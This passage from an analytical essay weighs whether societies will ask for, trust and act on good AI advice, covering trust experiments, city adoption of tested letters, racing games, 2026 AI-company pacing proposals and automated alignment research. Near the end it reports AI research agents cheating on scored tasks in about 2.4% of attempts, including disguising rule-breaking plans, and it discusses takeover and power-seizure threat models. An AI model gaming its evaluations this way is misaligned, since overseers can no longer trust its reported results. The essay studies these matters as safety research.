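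This gives optimists their best reply to the worry about judgment. If an adviser is reliably right when people can check its advice, they have some reason to trust it when they can't. People already reason this way about doctors. A patient whose doctor has cured several of her illnesses may follow his advice on diet, even though she won't know for decades whether it was good. Goldman similarly allows people to extend their trust from experts with a proven record to those the experts train or recommend.

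Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn from an AI system's record. Psychology students answered 30 puzzles in science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, some students had an assistant that was always right and others had one that was always wrong. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the student. Some students learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did. The table shows how often the assistant persuaded the student in the fifth conversation.

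| Fifth puzzle | Told the correct answers? | After a perfect record | After a record of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the answers adjusted their trust. Those who didn't were about as likely to believe an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row as one that had been right four times (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). Trust also started high and fell only when students saw mistakes. In another experiment, with feedback, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. A minister whose department doesn't track whether past advice was right will probably believe whichever adviser she is talking to, rather than stay neutral between them.

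The 67% in the table is also a warning about trusting an adviser because of its record. In that experiment, the assistant's last answer was always wrong, and the students had been about 95% sure of the right one. Two-thirds of them gave it up for the answer of an assistant that had been right four times before. An honest adviser wouldn't exploit its record like this, but it could make a mistake outside the area where it earned that record, and people would be less likely to catch it.

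A little knowledge did help. In the first conversation of the two earlier experiments, before the assistant had a track record, students worked on puzzles where they felt sure of their answers. The assistant persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On puzzles where students were unsure, it was as persuasive when wrong as when right. That fits the circularity objection, because the people who knew least were the worst at telling good advice from bad. But the students spent only a few minutes on the puzzles, so the result may not apply to a minister who has weeks and a staff to assess advice.

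### Where nobody can keep score

Trusting an adviser beyond its track record assumes that skill on checkable questions carries over to questions that are hard to check. Tadepalli regards whether skill carries over in this way as the critical question about AI progress, and notes that there is very little evidence on it because answers to the second kind of question are hard to score.

One of the few tests is not encouraging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) had AI models choose between two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, luck could easily move a score by ten points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

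The labels are expert opinions, and judging by the human figure, experts often disagree. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available, and it wasn't good at judging research plans, so a system's record in mathematics or programming seems a poor guide to how well it will do this. The rerun is also a reason not to assume that a new model judges plans as well as the old one did. This is a problem for anyone relying on AI to work out how to make later AI safe, because that job includes choosing between safety proposals.

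Dai's illegible problems, the ones that leaders overlook or don't understand, are harder still. An adviser can't build a track record on questions if nobody thinks to score its answers. If it raises such a problem, the leader has no earlier cases to compare it with, so a real warning may look much like a false alarm. Dai adds that some important problems are probably illegible even to leaders' advisers. He therefore thinks it very risky to deploy powerful AI just because people have solved all the problems they can see.

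Dai would like AI systems to become better at philosophy, but he worries that it may be much easier to make them look better. Nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics, because anyone can have its proofs checked. But people might hand important decisions to a bad AI philosopher, because a bad philosophical argument may go on looking good indefinitely. Dai also points out that countries can usually recover from bad economic policies, which may not be true of a society that uses new technology to make its present values permanent.

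Moral questions may never reach a point where a non-expert can verify the answer. If the minister's adviser tells her that the independence of future governments matters more than this year's savings, no later event will prove that advice right or wrong. She can check whether the adviser's facts are accurate and whether its principles lead to conclusions she finds monstrous. These checks are worth making, but two advisers with opposite moral views could both pass them.

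Her question about year fifteen is different because anyone will eventually be able to see the answer. In fifteen years it will be obvious whether the department can still check the system and take the work back, but by then the officers will have been gone for more than a decade.

### What a novice can reasonably trust

Critics of Goldman have argued that novices can't use his tests properly, since it takes expertise to know whether two experts are independent or whether a past success is relevant to the present question. If that were always true, the circularity objection would apply to the tests too. But checking a track record often takes much more ordinary skills than giving advice does. A junior official who knows nothing about automated benefits systems can write down two sets of forecasts and count how many in each came true.

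A novice can therefore judge whether to trust an adviser on questions that come up often and whose answers soon become plain to anyone. Many questions in government are like this, including whether a payment system works, how many people will claim a benefit next winter and whether reminder letters bring in more tax. Far fewer of the decisions that concern people worried about the AI transition are like this, since many are made only once and their results appear late.

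Some of the harder questions have parts that a novice can check. The minister could try the new system in one region for six months and have both advisers forecast how many experienced officers will leave and how many of the system's errors the remaining staff will catch. She would then have a track record for each adviser on the subject she is deciding about, which is more useful than a track record in mathematics. The record would be short, and it wouldn't tell her how much AI will change in fifteen years or how much future independence is worth.

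For the rest, she can use what she knows about motives. The contractor has a strong incentive to have its system play down the danger of dependence, so if even that system says the department couldn't take the work back, she has good reason to believe it.

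## Is good advice followed when following it is costly?

A minister who asks about year fifteen and believes the right adviser may still let the officers go. Her department may agree to keep a core of experienced staff but never arrange it. The cabinet may understand the danger and still prefer this year's savings, since a later government will have to deal with the damage. Or the cabinet may want to keep the officers but fear that neighbouring countries will automate, cut their taxes and draw employers away.

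We can tell these cases apart by asking what would change the outcome. Making the change easy could get the department to act. The cabinet that wants its savings would need compensation or a reason to fear the voters. The cabinet that fears its neighbours would act if they credibly promised to keep their own officers.

Only the department's failure is plainly a lack of competence. A cabinet that passes costs on to its successors may be very good at getting what it wants, and a country that won't take an expensive step alone may have reasoned correctly. All three count as a low score on acting in the formula for uptake, but an AI system would have to address each differently.

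### What cities did with their own results

The best evidence on inertia comes from American cities that had run their own experiments. From 2015 to 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services, helped city departments test changes to their letters and emails. In a typical trial, a department sent some people a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine and sent others the usual one. For *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos later asked the departments behind 73 of these trials, in 30 cities, whether they had used any of the tested versions since.

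The cities adopted a tested version in only 27% of cases, even though acting on the advice was unusually easy. The departments had helped design the new versions, the evidence came from their own residents, the changes cost little, and officials had cleared any political obstacles before the trials began.

| Kind of trial | Trials | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| New version had no effect or a negative one | 16 | 25% |
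| New version looked better, but perhaps by chance | 24 | 25% |
| New version was clearly better | 33 | 30% |
| City already sent a letter or email of this kind | 21 | 67% |
| Letter or email was new | 52 | 12% |

Cities were almost as likely to adopt a version that had failed as one that had clearly worked. In a policy brief on the study, DellaVigna and colleagues report that the 118 experts they surveyed had expected cities to adopt 47% of the clearly better versions. With so few trials, a real gap in adoption of 20 percentage points between good and bad versions could have gone undetected, so the evidence may have influenced cities more than the table suggests. But the difference made by an existing routine would be hard to explain away. Adoption rates differed by 55 points, when the experts had expected 11.

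DellaVigna and colleagues explain this as two decisions. A city first decides whether to send a letter at all, and then what to put in it. If the letter already goes out every month, somebody only has to replace the text, but if it existed only for the trial, somebody has to find the staff, set up the process and keep it going. The cities that dropped new letters sent nothing in their place.

The gap was just as large between departments of the same city, and it appeared for emails as well as paper letters, so neither differences in how well cities are run nor postage costs explain it. Large cities adopted somewhat more than small ones (32% against 22%), as did cities with a certificate for using data well (30% against 24%), but these differences could be due to chance. This is modest evidence against the steepest version of the toy model, in which action falls in proportion to competence.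 The evidence is modest because population and a certificate are poor measures of a city's competence.

The researchers also asked city employees what would have helped them adopt successful versions. Employees ranked higher priority from their leaders near the top, and stronger evidence and simple reminders at the bottom. An adviser that only improved the evidence would therefore have made little difference. The cities got only about a third of the improvement they would have had from adopting everything that worked. Private firms can be just as slow. When other researchers told 132 football makers in Pakistan about a more efficient production method, 14% adopted it.

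An AI system that can do office work is better placed than an adviser to deal with this. It could draft the new letter, compile the mailing list and send the letter every month, which would remove most of the work of starting a routine. Somebody with authority still has to give it the job, and the employees thought this step was the problem.

Inertia can also favour the better option. Before the minister signs the contract, the officers stay if nobody in her department does anything. Once she has signed and the redundancy scheme has opened, the changeover goes ahead by default, and stopping it takes a decision, a budget and somebody to do the work. So her adviser's warning would be much easier to follow before she signs than after.

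### When the advice is unwelcome

Conflicting interests are harder to deal with, because a better explanation may only show people more clearly what they would lose. In the November 2025 exchange under Wei Dai's list of neglected problems, the commenter who thought AI companies would refuse a solution to ethics even "on a plate" cited present-day products as evidence. An AI aligned with everybody's interests would decline to put large numbers of people out of work or fill the internet with junk, so companies couldn't sell it. The commenter therefore expects markets and governments to select the parts of alignment research that make AI serve them, and neither necessarily needs most people.

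Another participant replied that this doesn't apply to losing control of AI, because the heads of the leading companies would lose control too and don't want that. The participant conceded that some of them might like AI to make them all-powerful, but said that every one of them would accept a solution to the control problem.

The reply seems right as far as it goes, and it narrows the argument. Good advice has a fair chance of being followed when the person who must act would share in the disaster, but much less when the harm falls on others. Factory farming, the example in *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, is the second kind of case, since the animals have no vote and buy nothing. Michael Dickens concludes that an AI that worked out ethics would have to do what is right instead of what people want, which an intent-aligned system doesn't do. He adds that companies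 at least work on alignment, but mostly ignore the problems that would remain after it.

But people can change their behaviour without changing their moral views if the price changes. An AI system that helped develop a cheap and convincing substitute for meat might do more for animals than one that perfected the argument against eating them. Such help wouldn't rely on anybody's willingness to take moral advice, though somebody would still have to direct the system to the task.

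Dai wasn't sure how many conflicts of interest are real. If everyone would reach the same values after enough reflection, he wrote, then all present conflicts are mistakes, and a good adviser could in principle resolve them. He didn't think anyone could find out in the foreseeable future whether this is so. In any case, the minister's colleagues will still have their present values when the budget is due.

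The commenter's remedy was to spread power over AI more widely, which they thought would leave people with ordinary levels of competition and some room to do the right thing. Currently, an AI company head who becomes worried enough to slow down will come under pressure from investors, lose the job, or lose to a competitor. Many founders and early employees of these companies started out very concerned about safety but ended up racing anyway.

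A good objection to this was that if investors and rivals are what stop a worried leader, a leader with more power would be easier to convince, and many small AI developers would still have to compete with one another. Dai concluded that solving the problem means overriding markets somehow, for instance through regulation or international agreements. The commenter answered that abolishing the market wouldn't be enough either, because countries would then race for military reasons. By this stage the two had stopped disagreeing about whether leaders are selfish and were both describing a situation that could trap even an unselfish leader.

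### When acting alone is dangerous

In 2024, Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, predicted that the first human-level AI systems would follow orders, partly because such systems are easier to build than ones with good values of their own, and partly because the people in charge like power. Herd thought the first project to succeed probably wouldn't stop others from following, because it would have to sabotage rival projects and then watch for new ones. That could start a nuclear war, and the project's leaders might lack the nerve.

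More and more people would then control obedient systems that can improve themselves. Even with every AI intent-aligned, somebody would eventually tell one to hide, grow stronger and take over, and fear of this would give everyone else a reason to strike first.

Herd asked readers for counterarguments. One objected that if the first to attack wins, stopping rivals can't be so difficult. Another doubted that attackers have such an advantage outside biological weapons. The reply most relevant to the circularity objection was that every major player would have superhuman advice. An obedient system that foresaw disaster would presumably say so before carrying out an order, and if all the advisers could see that racing would probably end badly and that cooperation was possible, they would all tell their users. Herd similarly hoped that the first people to discuss world politics with a superhuman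 AI would find the danger so obvious that they would agree to stop.

Whether shared advice is enough depends on the stakes, as an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose two projects can each race or wait. Ending up ahead is worth 10 to a project, ending up behind is worth 2, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If both wait, there is no catastrophe and each has an even chance of ending up ahead, so waiting together is worth 6 to each. If either races, a catastrophe happens with probability *q*. A project that races alone is sure to end up ahead if there is no catastrophe, so racing alone is worth 10 × (1 − *q*), waiting alone is worth 2 × (1 − *q*), and racing together is worth 6 × (1 − *q*) to each.

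| Risk if anyone races (*q*) | Both wait | Race alone | Wait alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 9 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 25% | 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose both leaders believe the risk is 10%, and excellent advisers convince them that it is 25%. Each will still race, because racing is worth more whatever the rival does. If the rival waits, racing is worth 7.5 and waiting is worth 6. If the rival races, racing is worth 4.5 and waiting is worth 1.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both leaders end up with 4.5 even though they know they would each have had 6 if both had waited.

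If the advisers convince them that the risk is 50%, the game changes. A project whose rival waits now does better to wait as well (6 against 5). The change comes at a risk of 40%, where 10 × (1 − *q*) falls to 6. But a project whose rival races should still race (3 against 1), so each leader needs to know what the other will do. If *p* is the probability that the rival waits, waiting is better when

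6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above two-thirds. Private advice may not get a leader that far. A leader who knows that the rival has heard the same warning and believed it has much better grounds for confidence, which is why Goldhaber wanted rival powers to know that they were all considering the same advice.

So the reply to Herd works when the danger is extreme and everyone knows that everyone sees it. It fails when the danger is terrible but not quite enough to outweigh the prize. In this example, a one-in-four chance of catastrophe falls in that range.

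Leaders may also disagree about who is dangerous. In a comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Roger Dearnaley defended the AI company Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. He argued that leaving the race is a bad bet if Anthropic's leaders think things have roughly an 80% chance of going right when they develop the technology quickly, and perhaps only 60% when somebody else does. But rivals could each believe that they are the safer developer, and they couldn't all be right. Honest advisers might help a good deal here, because the disagreement is partly about facts, such as whose security is better.

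### The companies in November 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive asked for a collective slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democracies would try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, because the others depended on other companies and governments. Earlier that month, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good start but that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

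On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed a law that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would meanwhile try a 14-day wait on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

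In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, probably a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026). The effect is small because research continues during the delay. The group estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four.

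Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Researchers would keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. These estimates all rest on one model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

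Amodei and the forecasters can both be right. A six-week delay may lose a company a good part of its lead while making almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives. We would expect this from the two-player example when a company acts alone, because its rivals' progress keeps the danger nearly as high as before. Anthropic's stated purpose, however, was to have better security and alignment before training began, and a delay can achieve that without slowing anyone else.

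On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would agree on the limits, and each step up in capability would require safeguards first. At a staff meeting in September, Altman had already raised the idea of pausing voluntarily alongside rivals, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that consensus might be difficult.

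The leaders of two of the strongest AI companies said publicly on the same day that there should be limits. This is some evidence against the view that they can't understand the problem or don't care about it. A company trapped in a prisoner's dilemma and wanting a way out would also say this.

Many people thought the trap was an excuse. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November, says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The signatories included Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development stopped, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting it to go faster. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced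 in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed too.

A company held back by competition and a company following its own interest may behave alike for a long time. Their behaviour should differ when somebody proposes a rule that binds every company equally, because the first company would accept it even if it lost its lead as a result. Amodei's proposal would let the government block his own company's models, which counts somewhat in his favour. But a company gives up little by supporting a bill that hasn't passed, and a leading company could also gain from rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

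Amodei thinks a company can change its rivals' incentives by example. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Investors didn't punish the November announcement either. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

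One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the measures were small. Imitation also has a drawback. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that stays ahead so that others will copy its safety practices also makes them hurry to catch up.

### Changing what it pays to do

A stronger reply to the circularity objection is that AI could change people's incentives as well as advise them, by making agreements easier to reach and check. In the example with a 25% risk, a side whose rival waits gains 1.5 more by racing than by waiting. An agreement would remove that temptation if the expected penalty for cheating exceeded 1.5. With a penalty of 5, inspectors would need to catch cheating only slightly more than 30% of the time, so fairly imperfect verification could succeed in a case where advice failed.

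In automated negotiation, each side would tell its own AI agent what it wants, what it would give up and what it must not reveal. The agents could try thousands of possible deals, far more than diplomats have time for, and bring back the ones that both sides might accept. The minister wants her department to keep its knowledge, and the finance minister wants savings before the election. Their agents might find that keeping the three thousand most experienced officers preserves most of the knowledge while giving up little of the saving, or that the finance minister would pay for more of them out of later years' budgets. This doesn't require anyone to become wiser, because the deal gives the finance minister a reason to do what the adviser recommended.

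Businesses have already tried simple forms of AI negotiation. Walmart let a chatbot bargain with some of its suppliers over payment terms and discounts, and the chatbot reached agreement with most of them in its first trial. But Walmart and its suppliers already traded with each other, and a court would enforce their agreements. For a treaty on AI, governments would first have to agree to negotiate, give their AI agents real authority and tell those agents truthfully what the governments wanted. Each government would also need some reason to expect the others to keep their word, which negotiation by itself can't provide.

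Verification could provide it, but inspecting an AI company means seeing secrets that its rivals want. In confidential verification, an AI inspector would examine the records inside a sealed computer that neither side could tamper with. It would answer one question that both sides had agreed on, such as whether the company had kept its research within a limit. The operators would then delete the inspector and everything it had seen, whereas a human inspector would remember the secrets.

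Parts of this exist. In 2008, Danish sugar-beet farmers traded production rights in an auction that used encrypted bids, so the organisers could calculate a price without seeing any one farmer's bid. That protected the farmers' secrets but didn't check whether anyone was telling the truth. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are closer to verification, and Amodei reports that they have started work, but they are human and have access only because the company granted it.

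Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a plan that companies could start sooner. Each company would regularly disclose how it uses its computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Companies would then move computing power away from research that makes AI more capable. In their illustration, such research falls from 64% of the total to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Serving customers brings in money, so this would cost companies less than leaving their machines idle. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year. They think a year is probably too short, and want governments to use it to reach a more lasting agreement.

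Each of these schemes needs some agreement before it can begin. For audits, companies would have to agree on what counts as capabilities research, who may inspect, and what happens to a company that cheats. The auditor must also know about every data centre. Some agreements between competitors raise legal problems, and Amodei says these will need government help. Lifland thinks China would probably have to take part too, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead.

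This is a milder circularity. Rivals need a little trust to set up a system that would let them manage with less. Agreeing to count computer chips is a much smaller step than agreeing to stop, and it can come first. But the tools are easiest to introduce between parties who already trade, share a legal system or fear the same thing, and hardest between those whose rivalry causes the most danger.

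### More good advice than anyone can carry out

A society could ask the right questions, believe the answers, and have every reason to act, but still lack enough people to do the work. Computer security is a likely example, because an AI system can look for software flaws around the clock, while the staff who install the fixes have other work to do. A hurried fix can also break something else, so someone should test each one before it is installed.

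Suppose a team can properly test and install 20 fixes a week, and an AI system starts finding 60 real flaws a week. After a month, about 160 known flaws are still unfixed. If the team instead installs all 60 fixes each week without testing, and each has a 1% chance of taking the system down, the chance of at least one failure in any week is about 45%. Both problems arise even though every recommendation is correct, because there are more of them than the team can test.

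AI systems can do much of the testing too, so the limit isn't fixed. It will probably rise fastest for software, where an AI can try a fix on a copy of the system before anyone depends on it. The minister can't test changes on a copy of her department. The people who would run a six-month trial in one region are also preparing the national changeover, answering questions from parliament and keeping the old system paying benefits. If an adviser sent her forty sound recommendations in the month before the election, she would be less likely to carry out the one about the officers.

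## Can partial competence build up fast enough?

A department that can carry out only three of its adviser's forty recommendations can start with three that free up staff for the rest. If the minister's AI system drafts the answers to parliament's questions, the officials who used to write them have time to run a trial in one region, and what they learn will help with the national changeover. This is *bootstrapping*, or using a little competence to gain more, which makes further gains possible. People who hope for this can accept that cities ignore their own experiments and that leaders like advisers who agree with them. They only need people to act on some good advice and become better at using the next piece as a result.

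But AI systems will keep getting more powerful in the meantime, so the gains have to come quickly as well as build on one another.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith has worked out a detailed version of the bootstrapping view, though only for the problem of making very capable AI safe. He thinks success depends on people's ability to develop more capable AI safely (he calls this safety progress), judge how dangerous a given step would be (risk evaluation), and slow or limit AI development when safety requires it (capability restraint). AI systems could strengthen all three abilities by running alignment experiments, writing tests for dangerous behaviour, forecasting what a new model will be able to do, and helping rivals find a deal that both would keep.

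He then describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems help with AI research, which produces more capable systems that help even more. In the safety loop, people use the AI they can already use safely to strengthen the three abilities, which lets them safely use more capable AI to strengthen those abilities further. He thinks disaster is likely if the capabilities loop runs on AI labour while safety work still runs at human speed, at least if alignment turns out to be fairly hard and nobody slows down much.

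People can avoid this by speeding up the safety loop or slowing the capabilities loop. But as Carlsmith mentions in a note, if nobody builds more capable AI, safety researchers don't get better assistants either, so the safety loop partly stalls.

That is why the timing of restraint matters. In the sweet spot, AI systems could radically improve the three abilities but couldn't yet disempower humanity. If people can sustain only a limited amount of restraint, using it before the sweet spot gives them more time but only weaker AI to help, and using it afterwards means working with systems that could take over. But Carlsmith thinks people are right to be sceptical of a plan to race ahead and stop at the last second, and he isn't sure that restraint is limited in this way. Early efforts might make later ones easier, because people get practice at coordinating and have already set up some of what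 they need. Anthropic's 14-day wait might therefore achieve more than the short delay that forecasters expect from it, if rivals and regulators learn from it how to run a longer one.

Following the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Carlsmith argues that a very large number of modest improvements by many different people and AI systems could be enough, so no single project has to save the world. Suppose each of a hundred improvements removes 1% of whatever risk is left. Together they remove about 63% of it, since 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times is about 0.37. Even if people carry out only half of the improvements, they still remove about 40%.

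Carlsmith has three practical worries. AI systems may become good at improving AI long before they are good at making it safe. AI may pass through the sweet spot too quickly for anyone to get much use out of it. Or companies and governments may have the time and the tools but put too little money and computing power into using them. Only the last is plainly a failure of competence. Even a wise civilization could be unlucky in the order in which abilities arrive, since that depends partly on what is technically easy.

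### Bringing the useful tools forward

People may be able to change the order, however. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues for speeding up particular tools instead of waiting for them. Companies will build most of the valuable tools soon after they become possible, so nobody could bring one forward by decades. But markets take time to work, and a tool for inspecting treaty compliance has fewer customers than a coding assistant. Extra effort might bring an obviously profitable tool forward by only a few weeks, but a less obviously profitable one by many months or even years.

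A few months can matter a lot if they change which capability comes first. Suppose that in June attackers will get an AI system that finds flaws in power-grid software, and that a tool to repair those flaws will be ready in September. If the repair tool is ready four months earlier, defenders get a month to fix the flaws before attackers have their system, instead of being exposed for three months.

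Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest several ways to do this. Developers can collect data and design tests for the skill they want, such as a collection of known mistakes for training an adviser to warn people about mistakes. They can build software around an existing model to make it better at one task, which may be worthwhile even if the next model makes the software obsolete. They can persuade AI companies and governments to devote computing power to the tool, which will matter more as AI systems do more of the research. They can also deal with obstacles outside the AI, such as a bad interface, a lack of trust, or a government that isn't ready to buy.

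One group can usually do these things without anyone else's agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous capability more often takes consensus. For building tools, this is a good reply to the circularity objection. A society that agrees on little may still contain twenty engineers who can build a good negotiation tool. But they can't make negotiators use it, and they need some judgment of their own about what to build. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help a small clique gain and keep power, or let humanity commit to choices before it is wise enough to make them.

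### Loops that a few people can run

So far "people" has covered everyone from one research team to all the world's governments. In the comments under Carlsmith's essay, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, complained that the model also lumps different actors together. He pointed out that different developers can safely handle different levels of AI, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith answered that he had mentioned this complication in an earlier essay and left it out of the model to keep it simple. But it matters a lot to the circularity objection, because some loops require very few people to be competent.

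Automated alignment research is the best example so far. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to fix ten known failures of small open models, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the other agents' results and a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing how well it worked. After another AI system checked the code for cheating, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. Agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

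The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Raising a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test with a maximum of 1 counts as 0.5, because it closes half the remaining gap. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests using a geometric mean, so a method that did very well on two tests but made no improvement on a third scored zero. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

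For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one in all seven cases, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from didn't improve their results.

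In an early test that comes closer to Carlsmith's safety loop, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This early version had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, it scored 65% on an alignment audit, while the version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. So a weaker model did much of the work of aligning a somewhat stronger one, at least on the ten failures the audit covered.

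Hardly any of the usual problems with uptake arise here. A small team asked for help once, and the agents kept working without further requests. The team didn't have to judge the agents' arguments, because the hidden test showed which methods worked. The people who wanted the improvement could also make it themselves, without having to persuade a cabinet.

The team did have to know what to test for, and agents of this kind can't work on a failure that nobody has turned into a test. That excludes most of Dai's illegible problems and the job of choosing between research plans, which the best AI models still do poorly. Although their own experiment went well, Chen and colleagues also expect some serious failures to show up only when an AI system works on a task for days. Each experiment would then take much longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier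 to get. This is Carlsmith's worry about the order of arrival.

The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and more determined ones might evade it more often.

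Other loops of this size could run inside an ordinary government office. A manager in the minister's department could have an AI system interview the most experienced officers about difficult cases and turn their answers into lessons for new staff. Better-trained staff would give more useful answers in the next round of interviews. This would preserve some of the knowledge the department will need in year fifteen, and it wouldn't require a cabinet decision.

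### Loops that need nearly everyone

Most of this changes when the loop runs through a legislature. Suppose an AI system drafts an excellent law on who pays when an AI agent causes harm. Officials must take it up, ministers must find time for it, a majority must vote for it, and courts must apply it. One of Chen's agents could learn from a failed attempt on the same afternoon, but several years may pass before anyone knows whether the law worked, and by then half the people who voted for it may have left office.

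Treaties are harder still, because a few refusals can make the whole treaty fail. If ten countries must all sign and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten sign is about 35%. Making one country certain to sign raises this to about 39%. A hundred small safety improvements still do a lot of good if half of them fail, but a treaty that half the major AI powers reject may do almost no good.

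The three abilities in the safety loop therefore won't improve at the same speed. One company can make a lot of safety progress on its own. A few people can evaluate a risk, though others then have to believe them. Restraint requires most of the leading developers to take part, and it is the ability people will need most if safety research falls behind. Many post-alignment problems are more like restraint than safety research, because no research team can settle how to share power fairly or what AI systems are owed.

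But small groups can make safety easier for everyone else. Running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960 at the rate Chen and colleagues give, excluding the chips. A careless company that would never pay for a large safety programme might still adopt a free training method that fixes a known fault and leaves its product just as useful. One competent team would then have reduced how much competence the others need. This works best where safety is cheap and customers notice the fault, and much less well where being safe means giving up a lead over competitors.

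### Problems that won't wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it makes sense to leave some hard problems to later AI systems if those systems will be much better at helping with them. For example, there is little point in searching for drugs by hand today if AI will soon do it far faster. But they give several reasons why other problems can't wait.

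Some problems arise before there is AI capable of solving them. A group of people could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company, and would then control the more capable systems developed later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, because the AI would be helping people who already had some power. Intent alignment wouldn't undo the damage, since the later systems would do what the new rulers wanted.

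The chance to deal with other problems comes early, before the problems themselves arrive. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and these may affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. If really good AI advice arrives in 2029, it may come just after governments have set rules that will last for decades.

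Some delays remain even with excellent advice. Treaties take years to negotiate, and people need time to learn enough to make good decisions. Leaders often hold office for years, so whoever is in charge when the most capable AI arrives may have taken office long before then. These delays are a reason not to wait, even if every leader would listen to a good adviser.

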